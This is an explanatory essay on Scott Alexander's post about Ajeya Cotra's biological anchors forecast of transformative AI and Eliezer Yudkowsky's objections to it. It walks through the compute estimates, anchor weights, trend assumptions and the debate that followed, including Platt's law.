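# Scott Alexander's "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might or Might Not Work"

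## The forecast under dispute: Cotra's 2020 report

In *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*, a long post published on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 23 February 2022, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander judges a dispute over when human-level AI will arrive. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a median date of 2052. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in a December 2021 essay that estimates of this kind never work and that AI would probably come sooner.

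In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra treats computation as the bottleneck. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model, as distinct from the FLOP/s needed to run it afterwards.

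Nobody knows how much training compute a transformative model needs, so Cotra guesses from biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology, such as the computation a brain does in a lifetime. She then forecasts when somebody will be able to pay for that much compute. Because most of the inputs are rough, she works in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The question concerns only a single enormous training run that yields one transformative model. Alexander points out that Cotra thinks AI may be more likely to transform the world through many interacting systems, much as the Industrial Revolution came from many technologies. She uses the single run because one can try to calculate its cost.

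### From a brain to a training run

Cotra starts with the brain's computing speed. Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, had studied this at length and concluded that the brain probably performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The simple version of his argument multiplies the brain's roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons) by about one signal per second for each synapse and about one FLOP per signal. Cotra's central estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s.

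She then assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his plain-language summary of the report, that the factor of ten allows for the possibility that "digital brains" are less efficient than real ones. The evidence for this factor is loose. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra, had found that human inventions tend to use between ten and a thousand times more energy than their natural counterparts. Cotra also compared existing AI systems with animals of similar computing power. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, runs on about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and she judged the two about equally impressive, though Alexander asked what they were supposed to be impressive at. She settled near the low end of Christiano's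 range, partly because evolution also had to equip brains for many tasks that a useful AI could skip.

A computer that performs 10^16 FLOP/s is nothing exotic, and Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that manages 10^17. The trouble is training, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished model. Cotra estimates it with a formula:

**Train FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

- F is the FLOP that the model performs per subjective second. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to the report from a research group that studies AI trends, explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. For a language model that is three or four words.
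- H is the horizon length, in subjective seconds: how much experience the model needs before it learns whether what it did was good. One stretch of experience of this length counts as one data point.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network that training sets.
- K and α are constants estimated from earlier training runs and from theory. Together, K × P^α gives the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. Cotra's central value for α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data.

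Cotra derived P from F. Neural networks in 2020 used 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and she estimated that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Her central estimate is 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had about 10^11 parameters.

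With a short horizon of 32 seconds, each data point takes 10^16 × 32, or about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. Cotra's median total for this case is 10^31 FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10^13 data points, one for every ten parameters. The total rises nearly with the square of model size, because a bigger model needs both more computation per second and more seconds of training. If the tenfold penalty for human design should have been a hundredfold, the total would rise by almost a factor of a hundred.

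### How long is the horizon?

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought values from one subjective second to several subjective years were plausible. Because H multiplies everything else, that range alone changes the answer by eight or nine orders of magnitude.

The case for a long horizon starts with the fact that machines learn much less efficiently than people. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a professional player trains for a few. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a human at almost any language-based job. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that researchers were unlikely to write such a learning method by hand. They would have to train a model until it became a good learner, an approach called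 meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced good learners by selecting among whole lives, over generations that lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell a better learner from a worse one, H is also months or years.

Cotra gave an example that makes the theory at least somewhat testable. Suppose researchers want a model that masters an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a human, and that this takes an hour of play and a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. The absence of any such model in 2020 was therefore consistent with the theory, but also with plenty of others, including the view that the methods of the day could not do this at any price.

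But Cotra also listed several ways developers might get by with short horizons. Human raters can reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, as adults do with a child's homework. A model can learn single steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills learned on short problems, such as the rules of arithmetic, also carry over to long ones. She thought short-horizon models could largely do customer service, routine coding and research assistance.

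Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and one of her toy models shows how sensitive the average horizon is to the mix. In the model, a fraction q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and nobody in 2020 had a good way to measure q.

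Cotra therefore divided the range into three bands and treated each as a separate hypothesis. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium ones up to about 12 days, and long ones up to 32 years. The middle values are 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

### The six anchors

These three hypotheses have most of the weight in the forecast. Three more get their numbers from biology in other ways. In the table, each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor roughly describes the least compute that would have been enough with 2020 methods. The last column shows Alexander's rounder figures.

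| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight | Median in FLOP, Cotra | Figure in FLOP, Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, seconds to minutes per data point | 20% | 10^31 | 10^30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Same model, minutes to days | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 10^33 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Same model, days to decades | 15% | 10^38 | 10^36 |
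| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 | 10^24 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 10^33 |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 | 10^41 |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | 10% | – | – |

The evolution anchor, the strangest of the anchors, is based on the total computation done by animals with neurons, which have existed for about 10^16 seconds. To estimate how much they computed in an average second, Cotra used nematodes, tiny worms of which perhaps 10^21 are alive at any time. At 10,000 FLOP/s each, they perform 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 over the whole period. Alexander summed this up as the assumption that all animals are nematodes and everything else is a rounding error. Cotra's own reasoning was a little different, since by her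 figures the humans alive today compute about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, nearly as much as the worms. But there have been billions of humans only very recently, while the worms have probably existed in similar numbers all along.

Cotra did not think engineers would need as much computation as evolution used, because natural populations are far larger than an efficient search would need and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. By this count, all of AlphaStar's training used less computation than a single second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was more capable than the first jellyfish. She therefore put a 90% probability on the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, being enough for transformative AI. For the remaining 10%, she assumed no transformative AI this century.

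The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized F and the long horizon but cuts the parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra doubted this, partly because of the video game example. A mouse has about as much DNA as a human, so if genome size determined the training cost, a model that learns new games quickly would have cost two or three million dollars to train, and somebody would probably have built one.

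Alexander's figures for the neural network anchors differ from Cotra's by up to two orders of magnitude. He rounded the training compute to H × 10^30 FLOP, and his three results match the bottom of each horizon band (one second, a thousand seconds, a million seconds), while Cotra's medians reflect the middle. Her medians for the medium and long horizons are also somewhat higher than the product of the middle values, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions.

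The largest gap, a factor of 10,000, is on the lifetime anchor. Alexander gives the raw biological quantity, 10^24 FLOP (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds). Cotra starts from the same figure but makes two corrections. The first multiplies it by a thousand because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3's training data amounted to about a hundred human lifetimes of reading, babies may be born with useful assumptions about faces, objects and language, and in Christiano's comparison human products cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts. This correction, which Cotra called somewhat arbitrary in size, raises the median to 10^27 FLOP.

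Her second correction removes levels of compute that developers had already tried. AlphaStar's training used about 10^23 FLOP and produced nothing transformative, so Cotra set the probability of everything below that to zero. Between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, she applied a discount that fades out towards the top of the range. She reasoned that AI companies could have afforded much more than the roughly $1 million spent on AlphaStar, and would have spent it if they had expected a large profit. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and left a median of 10^28 FLOP. The discount has weaker support than the cut below 10^23, because it relies on what companies chose not to buy, and 10^27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion in 2020.

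Alexander makes the same objection to the raw figure in his prose, arguing that 10^24 is barely more than GPT-3 took, so if that were enough, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident. But a reader who sees only his list will think the anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, when Cotra's medians are 13 apart.

### From compute to a date

All of these figures assume the methods of 2020. As methods improve, it takes less compute to reach a fixed level of performance, and this decline is called algorithmic progress. One can also count it as an increase in effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year.

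Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained a series of later image classifiers, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a program that had set a record for classifying images in 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months for seven years. Software for a standard class of optimisation problems had improved at a similar pace for two decades, halving its running time about every 13 months. An older survey of six fields by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to a summary Christiano gave Cotra, who did not examine the survey in detail herself.

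Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than image classifiers had shown. Her reasoning, which Alexander reprints at length in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, is that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, so researchers can work directly on reducing the compute it needs. Nobody can do that for a transformative model that does not exist yet. The compute it needs can fall only as a by-product of work on other systems, and perhaps only once several separate problems (vision, language, movement) all need less compute. So she lengthened the halving time to 2 years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, 3 years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. Alexander's post gives the range as 2 to 3 years, which omits the lifetime anchor's figure.

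Cotra also capped the total gain by 2100 at about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long horizon and five for evolution. She set separate caps because there is less inefficiency left to remove if a transformative model already takes little compute to train. Hadshar quotes this reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament.

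The ceilings matter a lot, though they get less attention than the halving times. At one halving every two years, the medium-horizon anchor reaches its thousandfold ceiling in 20 years. At Hernandez and Brown's pace it would take 13, and after that the faster rate would make no difference. These figures cover steady improvement to existing methods. Cotra separately considered the chance of a breakthrough that makes an unworkable problem workable, such as a paradigm shift to a different kind of AI method.

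Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She expected many readers to change her numbers.

The other two trends are the price of computation and spending on training runs. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years, faster than the recent three to four years, because new chips looked promising and the longer historical trend had been quicker. She expected the price to level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. For spending, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, compared with about $1 million for AlphaStar, and that this figure would then double about every two years, reaching around $100 billion by 2040. The large technology companies already held $50 billion to $100 billion each in cash and could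 borrow more. She assumed that spending would eventually hit a limit of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a level she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

The forecast date is the year in which affordable compute catches up with required compute. For the medium-horizon anchor, a rough calculation puts that year in the 2040s. In 2020 the requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which would have cost $300 quadrillion. By 2040 better methods have cut the requirement to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. A dollar then buys 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10^30, about a tenth of the requirement. By 2050 the requirement has reached its floor, but chips are another 16 times cheaper and 1% of American GDP is around $500 billion, which buys 2 × 10^32 FLOP, more than the requirement.

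The same arithmetic shows why such uncertain inputs can produce a fairly definite date. Between 2025 and 2040, cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods together narrow the gap by about a factor of a million. During that period, a tenfold error in the required compute shifts the date by only two or three years. Once budgets and methods reach their limits, only cheaper chips and economic growth continue to narrow the gap, and the same error shifts the date by seven or eight years. The anchors that require the most compute therefore give dates that stretch far into the century or beyond it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that her full distribution for the required compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

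Cotra's model estimates when the compute to train a transformative model will become affordable. With all the anchors weighted and combined, it gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A transformative model needs other things besides compute. According to Epoch AI, Cotra thought the near-term probabilities were probably too high, since regulation or some unforeseen obstacle could cause delay, and the later ones too low, since researchers would probably have found other routes by then. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancel around the median, and rounded her own median to 2050.

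## Yudkowsky's objections and the replies to them

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary conversation in which he argues in turn with the roboticist Hans Moravec, an anonymous person on the internet and a character called OpenPhil. People replied within weeks, many of them in the comments on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded. Alexander condensed the essay into four arguments and quoted some of the replies. His summary is mostly fair, but it sometimes misattributes points and leaves out a few important answers.

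### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's first example of "the trick that never works", a phrase from his subtitle, is Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec worked out how much computation a machine would need to match the retina, scaled that up to the whole brain and got 10^13 operations per second. From the trend in computer speeds, he expected supercomputers to reach that level by about 2010. Several had passed it by the early 2000s, according to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), but human-level AI did not follow.

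Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. He says only the first can be plotted on a graph. In his view, the brain is a single data point about how much compute evolution needed, and evolution works nothing like engineering.

Yudkowsky illustrates his objection with power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People see that this would be absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. Neurons pump ions across membranes, while chips switch transistors. People know much less about how brains or future AIs use computation, and Yudkowsky thinks that if they knew more, matching the amounts of computation would look just as absurd. He makes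 the same objection to an estimate from around 2006 that evolution needed about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain. Alexander attributes that number to Cotra in his summary, but her own figure is 10^41.

Alexander adds his own illustration, in which a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space. The scientist extrapolates the growth of ocean liners and predicts spaceships for 2052, when ships would be as big as the moon.

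Moravec probably did not predict human-level AI by 2010, though. Christiano pointed out in the comments that the book only forecasts the price of the necessary hardware, which was to fall to $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Another commenter found a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Moravec remembers forecasting enough power in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. Alexander repeats the 2010 date without these details. A forecast for 2028 could not have failed by 2021, so it does not belong at the start of Yudkowsky's history of failures. His point about the unknown quantities does not depend on this example.

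Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, took the watts comparison literally and asked what would make it a good one. He would be interested in a forecast based on power if:

- researchers could separate the power that does useful computation from the power that machines waste
- AI performance improved systematically as this useful power increased
- AI systems were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use
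- they were also just starting to succeed at things like vision and speech recognition
- they had shown roughly insect-like abilities at roughly insect-like levels of power
- there were no clearly better measure with the same properties.

He thinks computation has properties like these. He also thinks human engineers are more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware. The insect condition is the shakiest, since it rests on judgements such as that AlphaStar is about as impressive as a honeybee. The list answers the charge that FLOPs are as arbitrary as watts, but it doesn't show that a brain's worth of FLOPs is the right threshold. Performance could improve steadily with compute and still reach human level at a thousand times the brain's compute, or at a thousandth of it.

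Karnofsky concedes a lot in his other defence, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees that Cotra's model "acts as if" developers will build AI by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly will not. He contrasts the model with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. He uses Cotra's work to decide which dates would surprise him. On her numbers, by 2060 developers could afford some absurdly large training runs and would have had 40 years to solve everything else, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

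| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of a soft upper bound. He objected that the bound holds only if the method works given enough compute, which he doubted. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design, with decades of further work, was a strong contender. This was probably their most important disagreement, and neither had much evidence on it in 2021. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* later restated the upper-bound argument, reducing it to the claim that AI labs will not be much worse than nature at turning compute into intelligence.

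The bounding defence also doesn't cover everything Cotra claimed. She expected the model's errors to roughly cancel around the median, so she recommended treating its probabilities as a rough central estimate. Yudkowsky's objection applies in full to anyone who follows that advice and quotes 2052 as a best guess.

### Halving times and paradigm shifts

Cotra's model accounts for better methods by assuming that the compute needed to build AI halves about every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that developers will find a different method, which her parameters may not describe, rather than make the one she models slightly more efficient each year.

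Yudkowsky tests the halving rate against the past. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, used the transformer, a network design from 2017. If the compute required halved once between those years, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with pre-2017 methods and about twice the compute. At the same rate, they could have played professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading professionals a decade later. He finds both implausible. In 2006 researchers were only starting to work out how to train networks more than a few layers deep. A year later, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models. The contestants had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results.

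The OpenPhil character protests that its model fits the past very well. When the character is asked how, Yudkowsky leaves its answer blank and notes that he cannot predict it. Alexander adds a line that is not in Yudkowsky's essay, in which the character says the model is not very sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress.

He also leaves out the real answer, which Cotra gave in the comments. Her compute requirement for a given year assumes a team about the size of AlphaGo's, with a huge budget and two to five years to work on the problem. She thought a good team on those terms could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was not sure of the ratios. Since her team may invent things as it goes, the literal backtests don't refute the model. But her claim also becomes much harder to check,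 because nobody knows what such a team would have invented.

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* reports OpenAI's finding that, after three years of progress, transformers beat an older design at English-to-French translation with 61 times less training compute. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero one year later with 8 times less compute. These figures imply halving times of six months and four months, respectively. They come from areas where someone had just had a very good idea, so they are probably not typical, but they suggest that Cotra's assumed halving time of two to three years was too slow. Astral Codex Ten later put actual algorithmic progress at about 200% a year, against the 30% Cotra assumed. A faster halving rate could account for that, so the discrepancy does not by itself prove the stronger claim that no rate will work.

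The most popular reply to the essay came from Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute. He argued that a forecast should give the most weight to compute because it has changed the most. The compute used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour had grown by only a few. Attempts to separate the contributions of hardware and software, including experiments that ran old and new software on old and new machines, tended to attribute more of the progress to hardware. More compute also leads to better software, since researchers can run more experiments and try methods that only work at scale. Moravec (1998) made a similar argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observing that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster machines.

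Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, replied that a constant number of researchers still produces new algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour does not mean that algorithms matter little. She asked whether any reasonable amount of compute would let alpha-beta pruning, a classic method of searching through possible moves, match AlphaGo. She asked the same about support vector machines, a pre-deep-learning technique, and the best image classifiers, and about a chatbot like Eliza, from the 1960s, and GPT-3.

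Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range of compute within which it keeps improving, and that extra compute above that range adds very little. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one may not do much better, perhaps by the equivalent of one order of magnitude of compute, though Xu said he had no idea whether that number was right. The new algorithm's main advantage is that it keeps improving at budgets where the old one has stalled. Xu counts most of that improvement as hardware progress, because it comes from adding compute that the new algorithm can use. This is partly a bookkeeping choice, since one could just as well credit the algorithm, without which the extra compute would have been useless.

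Kosoy restated Xu's model as a claim that researchers always find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that much becomes available. She thought this could justify biological anchors as upper bounds. Alexander quotes her on this but leaves out her further comment that she could not see how Xu's model justified the neural network anchors, which have most of the weight in Cotra's forecast. Those anchors assume that the methods of 2020 keep improving as they are scaled up to the size of a brain. If they stall first, researchers will switch to methods that may need a completely different amount of compute.

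Charlie Steiner objected that software might adapt to hardware, as Shulman said, and still change the compute needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, in ways much harder to predict than chip prices. He pointed out that modern chess programs beat older ones on the same machine, unless the machine is so old that it lacks the memory to load the modern ones.

Christiano responded by comparing the chess program Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. A team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner if it had modern software, or far more than 1,000 times less if it had modern hardware. Hardware progress therefore looks several times more important for reaching the 1995 standard of play. Software progress looks more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the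 old programs basically cannot get there by running on bigger machines.

The second comparison seems more relevant to forecasting AI. Cotra wanted to know what it would take to reach a level nobody had reached, much like someone in 1995 asking what it would take to play chess at the 2015 level. The comparison is limited, because chess is one game and deep learning in 2020 improved with scale much more than Fritz did. But Xu and Christiano both accept that old algorithms eventually stop improving with more compute, which is most of what Yudkowsky meant his backtests to show. They disagree with him about whether a suitable new algorithm reliably appears when the compute becomes available.

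Karnofsky thought a new paradigm could arrive by 2040 but saw no grounds for confidence that it would. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a leading contender through much of the field's history. He suspected that paradigms had changed more often before 2012 because less was working. Yudkowsky was not very confident about the date either, and put question marks after 2040 when he mentioned it. But he thought thirty years was enough time for several big changes in a heavily researched field.

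### Too late or too early?

Yudkowsky also says that Cotra's date is too late. He argues that as knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way to build a mind can only become more efficient, and developers have every incentive to find better methods. He says he saw in 2006 that the evolution estimate was much too high, though he didn't know what would replace it, because it described what someone would do if they had no idea how to design a mind.

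The obvious reply is that Moravec made the opposite mistake, predicting AI too early. If better methods always make AI arrive sooner than forecast, Yudkowsky should have told him in 1988 to expect it before 2010. Alexander finds this reply strong and adds that deep learning might fail altogether, leaving everyone to wait decades or centuries for the right idea, or that the next paradigm might need even more compute, as deep learning did.

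Yudkowsky answers that he would have told Moravec that a well-designed mind needs less than 10^13 operations per second. But he would have added that this doesn't help predict when people will know how to design one. He gives the criticism some weight, because he once went to a science fiction convention in a T-shirt spray-painted "Singularity 2005".

This answer works for Moravec, but if a compute estimate is no guide to the date, then overestimating the compute does not make 2052 too late. The OpenPhil character makes nearly the same point, and Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" to it. He then separates two claims. The first is that Cotra's estimate is very little evidence about when AI will arrive, and the second is that AI will arrive sooner, which he bases on a model he does not set out. Alexander's summary omits this concession, which makes the case for an earlier date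 seem to follow from the other arguments more than it does.

Alexander reports a compromise that Yudkowsky offered to people who insist on biological anchors. They could imagine a scale of computation, with the amount needed to re-run evolution at one end and the amount needed to run one brain at the other. Gradient descent, the method used to train modern neural networks, had already moved the requirement for AI about ten orders of magnitude away from the evolution end, and future discoveries should move it further. Yudkowsky called this "a clever argument" for people whose errors he could not all correct. He preferred to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer.

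Alexander compares evolution's computation with that of a human childhood instead of a single running brain. This improves the argument, because evolution's 10^43 operations are a total and can't be compared directly with a brain's 10^13 operations per second. But he also attributes to Yudkowsky the claim that Moravec went wrong by ignoring training. In Yudkowsky's essay, the OpenPhil character makes that claim, and Yudkowsky defends Moravec on the grounds that programmers in 1988 wrote a chess program and ran it, and nobody could have known that training would come to require most of the computation.

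A character called Humbali tells Yudkowsky that, since he might be wrong, he should spread his probability more widely and so move his median later. Yudkowsky replies that the same reasoning would justify a median 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely wide, but it implies 99% confidence that there will be no AI in the next thousand years, which is not humble. Alexander jokes about Humbali and skips the argument, though it also applies to a milder habit of Karnofsky's. Karnofsky would normally translate "mildly surprised" into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers this to 50% for 2060 because he thinks claims about AI carry a burden of proof. That may be sensible, but it needs a reason specific to AI, and uncertainty alone is not one.

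### Always thirty years away

In his last and rudest argument, Yudkowsky suggests that Cotra's model had enough adjustable parameters to produce whatever number felt reasonable. He cites Platt's law, the jibe that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050, which fits this pattern.

The writer Charles Platt seems to have said something a little different. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay through which Yudkowsky knew the remark, Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that, as Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Platt was complaining about how long people had been making these predictions. Vinge then said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

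Matthew Barnett tested the law on a collection of past forecasts from the research group AI Impacts. He plotted them against a line marking thirty years after the forecast date and judged the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards of a half-joke. Karnofsky objected that a trend fitted to the data would not lie close to that line. Barnett then ran an ordinary regression and agreed that the result did not look great for the law, because the trend implied that a forecast made in 2020 would give a date more than thirty years away.

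Such regressions are sensitive to outliers, so he tried again without forecasts of dates after 2100, a cut-off he called super arbitrary. The fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. But the cut-off allows a forecaster in 1960 to look 140 years ahead and one in 2020 only 80, which lowers the recent end of the line. Steiner thought only the data since 1994 were even semi-decent, and he put their median at about 35 years. All this supports "a few decades" quite well but doesn't support "thirty years" very well.

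Individual forecasters do not fit neatly either. By his own account, Moravec thought in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the necessary computing power in ten years. By the end of the 1970s his figure was about twenty years, and in *Mind Children* it was thirty or forty. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. When someone on a mailing list remarked that Moravec's dates kept slipping, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that his own estimate had moved from 2030 to 2020 to 2010, "so it all balances out."

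Karnofsky also objected that the method does not force anyone to a median of thirty years. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had used Cotra's report to reach medians of fifteen years or less. He is right, but this partly confirms Yudkowsky's suspicion about adjustable parameters. If one careful user can get fifteen years from the model and another can get forty, their existing beliefs can strongly affect the result.

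His better objection was that resembling past forecasts counts against a forecast only if the past ones were bad. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for a technology nobody knew how to build. It looks even better if AI arrives as early as Yudkowsky expected. Somebody who says "a few decades" will eventually be right, and Yudkowsky himself thought that time was close. Adam Shimi, who defended much of the essay in the comments, thought Platt's law was the least important thing in it and that the other arguments would stand without it.

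## Alexander's verdict and the responses of 2022

Alexander raised doubts of his own about Cotra's report before discussing Yudkowsky's essay. By his count the anchors spanned seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Other forecasts were similar. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted before the report came out gave a median of 2062 for AI that could outperform humans at all tasks. An optimist, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten, might think of the 371 known proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, which all agree because the theorem is true. A pessimist would be more suspicious, and when Alexander later discussed Platt's law, he suggested that everyone might be fudging the numbers towards the same comfortable distance.

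The agreement is less remarkable than it looks. The four anchors are evidently the lifetime, short-horizon, medium-horizon and genome anchors, which span nine orders of magnitude on Alexander's figures and about six and a half on Cotra's medians. The long-horizon and evolution anchors are at the top of the seventeen-order range, and they don't give dates near 2050. The four that agree also share one forecast of chip prices and spending. Under that forecast, until about 2040, a thousandfold difference in required compute changes the date by less than a decade. The four dates are not independent proofs, because if the forecast is wrong, all of them are wrong.

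Alexander notes that the outside forecasters on Metaculus could have read the report. The survey is better evidence because it came before the report, though he warns that its answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

### Ships as big as the moon

Alexander also worried that computation might be the wrong thing to measure. He illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who expects spaceships once ocean liners are as big as the moon. It is 1858, and the new liner *Great Eastern* is about 200 metres long. The trend in ship length passed 100 metres around 1843, which gives a doubling time of 15 years. The scientist suspects that the *Great Eastern* is an outlier, so he rounds this up to 18 years. He believes the moon is 350,000 metres across, or 1,750 times the length of the ship. Reaching that size takes about 10.8 doublings, or 194 years, so he predicts spaceships in 2052.

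Alexander cheerfully admits that he fudged the numbers to match Cotra's date. Without the rounding, the answer would be 2020. With the moon's real diameter, which is about ten times the figure he used, it would be around 2110.

Cotra answered the charge that FLOPs are no substitute for understanding by arguing that, with enough computation, one can succeed with very little understanding. A program could play Go by searching every possible game, given vastly more compute than exists, and somebody with no idea how to design a mind could in principle re-run evolution. On this view, learning how to build AI means finding less compute-intensive ways to do something already possible, which her model includes as algorithmic progress. Alexander has his scientist reply that one could always stand the ship on its end and climb up it into space.

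This is a good joke against the evolution anchor. It is weaker against the others, because AI systems had been improving as developers used more compute, whereas longer ships had come no closer to space. The analogy still shows that a smooth trend and a natural-looking threshold are not enough without a reason why crossing the threshold would produce the predicted result.

### The spreadsheet

Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could try their own assumptions, and Alexander did. He found the lifetime anchor more plausible than she did and the genome anchor less so. He gave five of the six anchors a weight of 20% each and the other, apparently the genome anchor, a weight of zero. He also thought she was too optimistic about budgets, growth and chips.

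| Input | Cotra | Alexander | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 20% | Earlier |
| Weight on long-horizon and evolution anchors | 25% | 40% | Later |
| Weight on "none of these" | 10% | 0% | Earlier |
| Limit on spending, as a share of GDP | 1% | 0.1% | Later |
| Economic growth | 3% a year | 2% a year | Later |
| Halving time, compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.5 years | Earlier |
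| Halving time, price of compute | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | Later |

Alexander changed almost everything at once, which moved the median from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". Some of his changes made the date later and others made it earlier, so the overall shift doesn't show that the forecast is robust.

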